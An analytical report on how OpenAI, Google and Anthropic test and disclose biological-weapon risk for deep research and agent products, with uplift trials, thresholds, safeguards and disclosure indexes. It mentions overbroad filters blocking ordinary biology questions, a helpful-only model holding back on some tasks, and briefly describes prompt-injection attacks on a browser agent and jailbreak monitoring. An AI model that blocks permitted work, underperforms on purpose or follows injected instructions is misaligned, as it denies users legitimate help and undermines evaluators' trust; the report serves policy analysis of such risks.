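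The two decisions commit the companies to different things. OpenAI's framework has no formal category for uncertain cases, so the company used the same label it uses for confirmed ones. Google has an intermediate step, the alert, and a separate designation for when it "cannot rule out" that a model is at the CCL. Deep Think received both, while Gemini 3.7 Flash received only the alert. Flash's rating is therefore a weaker warning than OpenAI's High label, even though the evidence behind it looks at least as worrying.

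Google's system describes doubt more accurately than OpenAI's and, unlike OpenAI's, gives the company a way to withdraw a warning. But Google withdrew its warning about Deep Think without showing the evidence, around the time it rewrote the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) had rated the level of detail in Google's CBRN reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro "moderate", compared with "high" for Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. Moderate detail isn't enough if Google wants outsiders to accept a downgrade.

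The downgrade affected customers less than it might have because Google kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although both were below the alert threshold. Google strengthened those safeguards in the summer of 2026.

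## Anthropic's findings for Claude

Anthropic also reports biological risk by model. Visitors to its online collection of safety summaries select a model (Anthropic, 2026), and neither the Research feature nor the browser extension appears to have its own biological risk report. The launch page for Research, *Claude takes research to new places* (Anthropic, 2025), doesn't mention biological risk.

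For its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, Anthropic has concentrated on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack the agent. Its defences had cut the success rate of these attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% by launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to security risks but doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely. These attacks mainly endanger the user, so the figures don't measure whether the extension could help someone make a weapon.

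Anthropic has published more relevant evidence about Research, because the participants in its main biological trial could use it.

### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, on 22 May 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company acknowledges that it had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards.

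Before it finished testing, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next top model even if it hadn't established the need. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold, but that Anthropic expected later models to come close to it soon. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and to start finding their faults. Anthropic then found another reason when it tested Opus 4, which did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests and which some outside testers thought was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

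According to the announcement, Anthropic's policy requires the higher safeguards if a model has reached the threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic presents activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution that its policy allows, but the rule as described required ASL-3 if Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule, so OpenAI needed a separate argument for treating ChatGPT agent as High.

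Anthropic designed most of its tests to rule out danger, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score does not show that a model has crossed the threshold. Tests that can show this are harder to run and usually involve human participants.

### The trial on planning a weapon

Anthropic ran one such trial for the Claude 4 system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, including access to extended thinking (more reasoning before each answer) and Research. Staff at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

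| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | — |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The ratios are consistent with the averages. Dividing the rounded scores gives 1.68 and 2.52, and rounding explains the small differences. The ratio with Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 under the same marking scheme.

Anthropic recruited the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply contractors. It calls them novices but doesn't describe their training or say whether it assigned them to groups at random. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) nevertheless credited Anthropic with the only such trial among seven AI companies.

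Opus 4 users scored 38 points higher than the control group, whereas OpenAI's quizzes two months later found no large gain. The results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards and had two days instead of an hour. Anthropic's design is much better for judging what a deep research product could contribute, because participants had time to let the model search.

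Anthropic says it compares Claude's users with people who have the internet because the internet is the most accessible alternative. The Claude 4 card, however, defines the threshold relative to tools available in 2023, which included chatbots. The control group apparently didn't have chatbots, so if Anthropic means to count them, the trial somewhat overstates the uplift.

### How a low control score distorts the ratio

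Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That is a sensible reading given the small size of the trial.

The control group's score is the denominator, so a small error in it has a large effect. The card's text doesn't define the ± figures. If they are 95% intervals, the control group's true average could be anywhere from 12% to 38%. Leaving Opus 4's score at 63%, the ratio would then be anywhere from 1.7 (63 / 38) to 5.3 (63 / 12). To allow for error in both groups, one can solve for the ratios *r* at which the gap between the Opus 4 score and *r* times the control score just equals the combined margin:

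(63 − 25*r*)² = 13² (1 + *r*²)

The solutions are about 1.6 and 5.4, and both of Anthropic's limits fall between them. If the ± figures are instead standard deviations of individual scores, the range for groups this small would be somewhat narrower. Either way, the trial doesn't establish whether Opus 4 is above or below 2.8.

The same ratio can also describe very different gains. A score that rises from 2% to 5% and one that rises from 40% to 100% both reach 2.5 times the control score, but the first gain is 3 percentage points and the second is 60. When the control group scores close to zero, even a slight improvement produces a large ratio.

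No result in this trial could have met Anthropic's standard for significant additional risk, because the control group scored 25%. Perfect plans from every Opus 4 user would have given a ratio of only 4, below the limit of 5. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which presumably means 80 points, but the largest possible gain was 75.

A high score also doesn't mean that a plan would work. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical mistake. If one such mistake is enough to ruin the project, both groups had a success rate of zero, and the ratio describes improvement among failed plans. The ratio is still useful evidence, because a more persistent person might correct the remaining mistakes, but it doesn't mean that Opus 4 made anyone 2.5 times as likely to obtain a weapon.

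### The other tests, and which had web search

Opus 4's most worrying result came from two long virology tasks that it carried out as an agent. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. The 83% is stronger evidence than the phrase "could not rule out" suggests, but it was the best of five attempts, and a user who can't tell good attempts from bad ones would do worse.

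Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the middle range where Anthropic's rules call for more testing. Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 safeguards, relying partly on Deloitte's experts, who found it similar to Sonnet 3.7, and partly on the planning trial. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic planned more tests and didn't expect them to change its decision. Its conclusion about Sonnet 4 may well be right, but the published evidence is weaker than it would be for a model that scored below 50%.

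Other results were more reassuring. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well below the limit of 27. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. After three days of testing, Deloitte's experts thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but still made errors that would stop many attackers.

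The Claude 4 card gives the following information about web access:

- **Planning trial:** participants could use Research.
- **Long virology tasks:** the model had search and specialist biology software.
- **Knowledge tests:** Anthropic says it generally provided search and research tools, without confirming this for each test.
- **LAB-Bench, on practical biology:** no search.
- **Computational biology tasks:** the model had specialist software and large databases, and could sometimes find answers in the literature.
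- **Expert red-teaming and the remaining tests:** not stated.

Anthropic doesn't report scores for the same test with and without search, so readers can't tell from the card how much the web contributed to any result. The only visible effect is contamination. On some computational tasks meant to measure analysis of new pathogens, models got very high scores by finding published results or remembering them from training. OpenAI's comparisons for deep research are flawed, but they give more information about the web's contribution.

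Anthropic also described SecureBio's virology test (VCT) as saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human experts' average. Epoch AI had named the same test as an exception to the saturation of public biology questions, but it was using the word differently. Anthropic meant that models had passed its threshold, while Epoch AI meant that they were close to answering every question correctly. A year later Anthropic's best model scored 56%, so the test could still measure progress but could no longer rule out danger.

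### The safeguards

The main ASL-3 safeguard is a set of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic listed forbidden uses, legitimate uses close to its threat models, and clearly harmless uses. It had an AI model generate examples of each kind, then trained other models on them to recognise harmful exchanges. The filters scan Claude's inputs and outputs, and can stop an answer while Claude is writing it.

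ASL-3 is supposed to cover all CBRN weapons, but the filters initially covered only biological ones, according to a footnote in the longer report. By 2026 they covered chemical weapons too.

Anthropic's filters are meant to stop extended assistance and universal jailbreaks, not to block every dangerous fact, because Anthropic assumes that an attacker would need help over a long period. This approach suits a product that searches the web, where single facts are available anyway. It also makes the safeguards depend on detecting when a series of ordinary questions together amount to a weapons project.

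Anthropic uses slower systems to review conversations afterwards. It also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and has security firms watch forums and black markets for them. When it learns of an attack, it generates many variations and trains the filters on them, a process it expects to take days or weeks. A pre-launch bounty programme and other testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic says it can block. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the filters.

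Anthropic said it hoped to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state from stealing the model's files. It reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the files. It also limits how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the files or the limit, but if they were one terabyte and one gigabyte an hour, copying the files would take about six weeks, which would give staff time to notice.

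### CB-1 and CB-2

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can help a non-novice on a well-funded team by replacing the rare experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons of that kind.

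| Model | Date | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not ruled out | Far from the threshold then in use |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Judged below CB-2, with much less clarity than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Judged below CB-2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Judged to have CB-1 capabilities | Judged below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |

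Anthropic's wording on known weapons became firmer. Its original ASL-3 decision was a precaution, and in June it was still treating its best model as having CB-1 capabilities because it was hard to be sure whether the model had them. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capabilities.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is generally available, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and is for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two explains why the company placed the model near the CB-2 threshold.

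The strongest evidence came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Three plant disease specialists and three generalist biologists, all with doctorates, each worked with an expert in language models to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. After 16 hours, two of the generalists' teams had produced better plans than all three specialists' teams. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

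Anthropic took the generalists' top two finishes as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to establish that, because generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five if all six teams had been equally good. Every team used Claude, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would be without it. The time saved is an estimate, but even the lowest figure implies a very large gain in speed.

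The weapons trials with human participants also had weak comparisons. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but no scores. In biology, five teams of three used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and the card mentions no control group. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Participants in the biology exercises generally had web search and research tools. Expert reviewers found the model's citations more accurate than those of its predecessors, but it still sometimes invented references.

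Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 because it rarely came up with ideas that experts considered new and often went along with plans even after noticing their flaws. Anthropic also gave less weight to good results from short exercises, because AI models tend to do worse in real work. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's designs would work. The version without refusals also showed some tendency to hold back on a small share of harmful tasks, though Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

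### Objections and replies

Critics have attacked both the rules and how Anthropic applies them. When the ASL-3 activation was reported in May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that such policies are voluntary in the United States. A company can therefore rewrite the conditions it set for itself. Anthropic's reports answer only part of this complaint. They disclose that the first version of the safeguards would almost certainly be imperfect, but disclosing more doesn't make the policies binding.

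In *Claude Opus 4.6* (early 2026), thezvi agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might give the wrong answer for Opus 5. The June card partly supports this worry. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it found compelling evidence against doing so, and that the automated tests were only one indicator among several. This default is cautious for known weapons, but for new ones Anthropic treated a model near the threshold as below it.

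gentic.news' *Anthropic’s CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argues that such judgments are biased towards "not crossed" because dangerous ability is hard to measure, and proposes intermediate warning levels. Google's alert threshold is one version of that idea. Under the rule Anthropic described in 2025, a model so close to the border would have needed the next level of safeguards, because nobody had shown that it was sufficiently far below. Anthropic did add safeguards against the CB-2 risk, so its negative verdict mattered less than it might have.

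Fable 5's new filters block a wide range of advanced biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic concedes that it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, and promises to refine the filters. It was also setting up a programme to give vetted biologists fuller access.

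The filters don't help if someone steals the model, and CB-2 concerns well-resourced groups, which may include states. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security, which it had designed against attackers without state backing. It acknowledges that a determined and highly capable state "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. It doesn't believe such states are making this a priority, or that the danger is greater than with rival models on the market. It judged the overall risk low, but higher than for any earlier Anthropic model.

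## What was published, when, and how outsiders graded it

A safety report can help customers decide whether to use a product, and help outsiders argue against its release, only if it comes out before those decisions are made. A late report may still lead the company to add a filter or withdraw a feature. But by then customers rely on the product, and critics have to persuade the company to withdraw something rather than delay it. People who want to misuse the product have also had access to it in the meantime.

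| Product or model | Available from | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Deep Research | December 2024 | None of its own | — |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | April 2025, no earlier than the 9th | More than a week |
| Claude's Research feature | April 2025 | None of its own | — |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None |
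| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | None |

### How the companies explained the delays

OpenAI first offered deep research to Pro subscribers. It says it completed safety tests, evaluations under its Preparedness Framework and governance reviews before that launch. It then did more human and automated testing of selected risks before widening access.

That is a good argument for releasing a product in stages, since a small group of users can expose problems before everybody has access, but a weaker one for publishing nothing. If OpenAI had finished the framework evaluations by 2 February, it presumably knew that deep research rated medium for biological risk and was close to high. It could have said so on launch day and updated the card later, but people paid for the product for 23 days before they could read the warning.

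Google's delay drew more criticism. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, say the omission appears to violate promises Google made on three occasions. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than any before them, including the results of dangerous-capability tests. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

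Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, it hadn't published one. It also didn't answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in its risk assessments.

As quoted in the article, the promises set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still kept them. But such promises are worth very little when a company replaces its models every few months. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and look into its safety afterwards. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought that companies that couldn't keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly, and that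 lawmakers should impose enforceable requirements.

OpenAI avoided this problem with ChatGPT agent by publishing the card on launch day. Customers could learn before they first used the product that OpenAI was treating the launch as High capability. Outsiders still had no time to contest the release beforehand. In June, OpenAI had warned only that it expected upcoming models to reach High.

A launch-day card can also come after thousands of people have used the model inside the company. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey of AI companies, only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use. It indicated that outsiders had finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". An outside tester who finds a serious problem then can still influence the public release, but not the decision to give the model to staff.

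### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), hosted by MIT, records what the makers of 30 AI agents had disclosed by 31 December 2025. It is the broadest survey of whether agent products have their own safety reports.

The researchers used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then screened them by hand. A product had to work with little supervision, plan towards a general goal, handle varied tasks and act on its surroundings. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls on its own and being able to change things on a computer. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming and suitable for general tasks. In addition, either the product had to attract substantial public interest, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or have joined one of several industry groups or safety agreements.

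These rules selected 12 chat services, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for automating office work. No deep research product is listed separately, because the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity are treated as part of those chat services. The index is therefore much more informative about browsing agents than about deep research.

For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields, such as price, the model behind the product and how users can stop it. Eight fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks evaluated, internal test results, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries for the 30 products, 135 (56%) were blank because the researchers found no public information.

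| What the developer disclosed | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Any information about third-party testing | 7 |
| Third-party testing that the researchers counted as documented | 3 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four products with their own reports were ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and two coding agents, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. Elsewhere, Staufer and colleagues call ChatGPT agent one of only two such products. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't one of the 30 products on the AI Agent Index website, so the researchers apparently credited its card to Google's chat service.

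The count of products with outside testing has a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues name Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as the three products with documented third-party testing. But the AI Agent Index entry for OpenAI's agent lists SecureBio as an outside tester, so the number should be at least four. Vague disclosures may explain the rest of the gap between three and seven. According to the index, for example, Google mentions external raters for Gemini but doesn't name them.

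These errors don't change the overall finding that most agent products came with no published safety results of their own. Almost twice as many makers disclosed capability scores as disclosed internal safety results.

### Products without a report

Perplexity released its Comet browser on 9 July 2025, eight days before ChatGPT agent. The AI Agent Index's entry for Comet records no safety framework, internal safety results or third-party testing. The only risk the researchers found Perplexity had evaluated was prompt injection, which mainly endangers the user. Comet does have a bug bounty. It works with less supervision than ChatGPT agent because it generally carries on by itself once the user has given it a task.

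Perplexity's main chat service and the Opera Neon browser also have no agent-specific card. OpenAI published a detailed card for ChatGPT agent, but the researchers found none for its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Two Chinese-founded services, Manus and Moonshot AI's agent, disclosed the least, each with information in only one of the eight safety fields. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight.

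None of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index belongs to xAI, the maker of Grok, so the index provides no evidence about whether xAI publishes safety findings for its research or browsing products.

A product may have been tested even if its entry is blank. The researchers used only public documents, mostly in English and Chinese, and ran no tests themselves. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% responded, and four products' developers provided substantive comments. The researchers also recorded features of the agent but not of its underlying model, so a product can have a blank entry even if its model was thoroughly tested.

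### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies. It published editions of its AI Safety Index in summer 2025, winter 2025 and July 2026. For the 2026 edition, seven independent reviewers examined nine companies in six areas and graded each company against a fixed standard. The institute then averaged the grades.

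The area closest to this subject is risk assessment. Its six criteria are whether a company:

- tests for dangerous capabilities;
- explains how it brings out a model's full ability in those tests;
- runs controlled trials of uplift with human participants;
- has outsiders check its evaluations;
- lets outsiders test models before release;
- pays people to report safety flaws.

The institute added two criteria in 2026, both in another area, so these six criteria stayed the same after the winter edition. The institute didn't assign them fixed weights.

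| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The 2026 report lists OpenAI's overall grade as C in its tables but C+ in one passage. C is probably right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ represents 2.3. Anthropic was also close to a higher grade, scoring 2.66 when a B− represents 2.7. Small differences in the reviewers' opinions could have changed either company's grade.

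When the winter edition appeared, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported on the very low grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta's grade has since improved slightly, while the other two have received failing grades.

### What the reviewers said about dangerous-capability tests

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, although three companies shared a letter grade. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. Google DeepMind's model cards were somewhat less detailed. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which included no data on AI research and too little effort to bring out what the model could do.

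The reviewers also faulted every company, including the leaders, for not running a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined. This finding may already be out of date for Anthropic, whose card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports some small trials. Anthropic published that card later in June 2026, after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. A tester who depends on the company for income and permission to publish has reasons to be lenient, though specialists need to be paid and payment doesn't make a test wrong. One reviewer also complained that the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to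 test.

The institute's survey is the nearest thing to a response from the companies. The institute sent them 35 questions on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and the institute published their answers in full. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply. Until then, xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition.

The overall grade is a poor guide to how well a company tests for biological risk. The six areas count equally towards it, so if reviewers also weighed the six criteria for risk assessment equally, dangerous-capability tests would make up one thirty-sixth of the overall grade. Some of the rest depends on whether a company agrees with the institute, which credits companies for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The risk-assessment grade is more useful, but it too depends heavily on disclosure. The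 institute admits that it can't easily tell bad practice from bad transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

The reviewers worried most about whether the companies would keep their promises. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

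### One report per model or one per product

Google and Anthropic publish their biological findings by model, and OpenAI has moved in the same direction since ChatGPT agent. This makes sense because almost every product in the AI Agent Index relies on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. Few people are qualified to test for biological risk, and they would waste much of their time if they repeated their tests for every new feature. Testing a helpful-only model with good search tools can also show roughly how much any product built on it could provide. A company that uses another company's model may not have access to a helpful-only version, and so couldn't run that test.

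Staufer and colleagues nevertheless want reports on individual agents. They argue that an agent's behaviour depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model, so documenting only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. Two findings support this argument. In Chen and colleagues' profiling study, the same Gemini model behaved very differently in two products, and ChatGPT agent's scores dropped when the product changed during SecureBio's tests.

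Reporting only by model can also leave the public without any report for a while. OpenAI's deep research ran on an early version of o3 and reached customers about ten weeks before OpenAI published the card for o3. If OpenAI had reported only on models it released under their own names, deep research users would have had no safety findings during those weeks. Customers can look up a model's report only if the product's maker says which model it uses, and the AI Agent Index could not determine which model Comet uses.

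A separate report is most justified when a product gives its model more tools or working time than the model had during testing. If the tests included everything the product offers, a second set of biology scores would add little, but the company would still need to name the model and test the product's own filters.

By this standard, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent is good, since it covers both the product's abilities and its filters. Anthropic's planning trial partly covers Research, because participants could use it. Google's reports are the least adequate for a deep research customer, because they don't establish whether the model could search during its biological tests. A page or two on the model, test tools and safeguards behind Deep Research would take Google far less work than a new evaluation.

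### What the law requires

Bankston wanted enforceable rules, and some now exist. For its 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of how its criteria relate to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in California, New York and Illinois.

As enacted in September 2025, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A delay like Google's in 2025 would break this deadline if the law covered the model. The law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger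 security.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The EU's rules send more of the information to regulators. Under the AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they don't have to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model that poses a systemic risk. They have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce such risks.

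These rules mainly cover models and their developers, so they leave a gap for products. OpenAI trained the model behind deep research specifically for browsing, which might count as a substantial modification under California's law. But a company probably doesn't have to publish a new report if it adds a browser to an unchanged model or builds a research product on another company's model.
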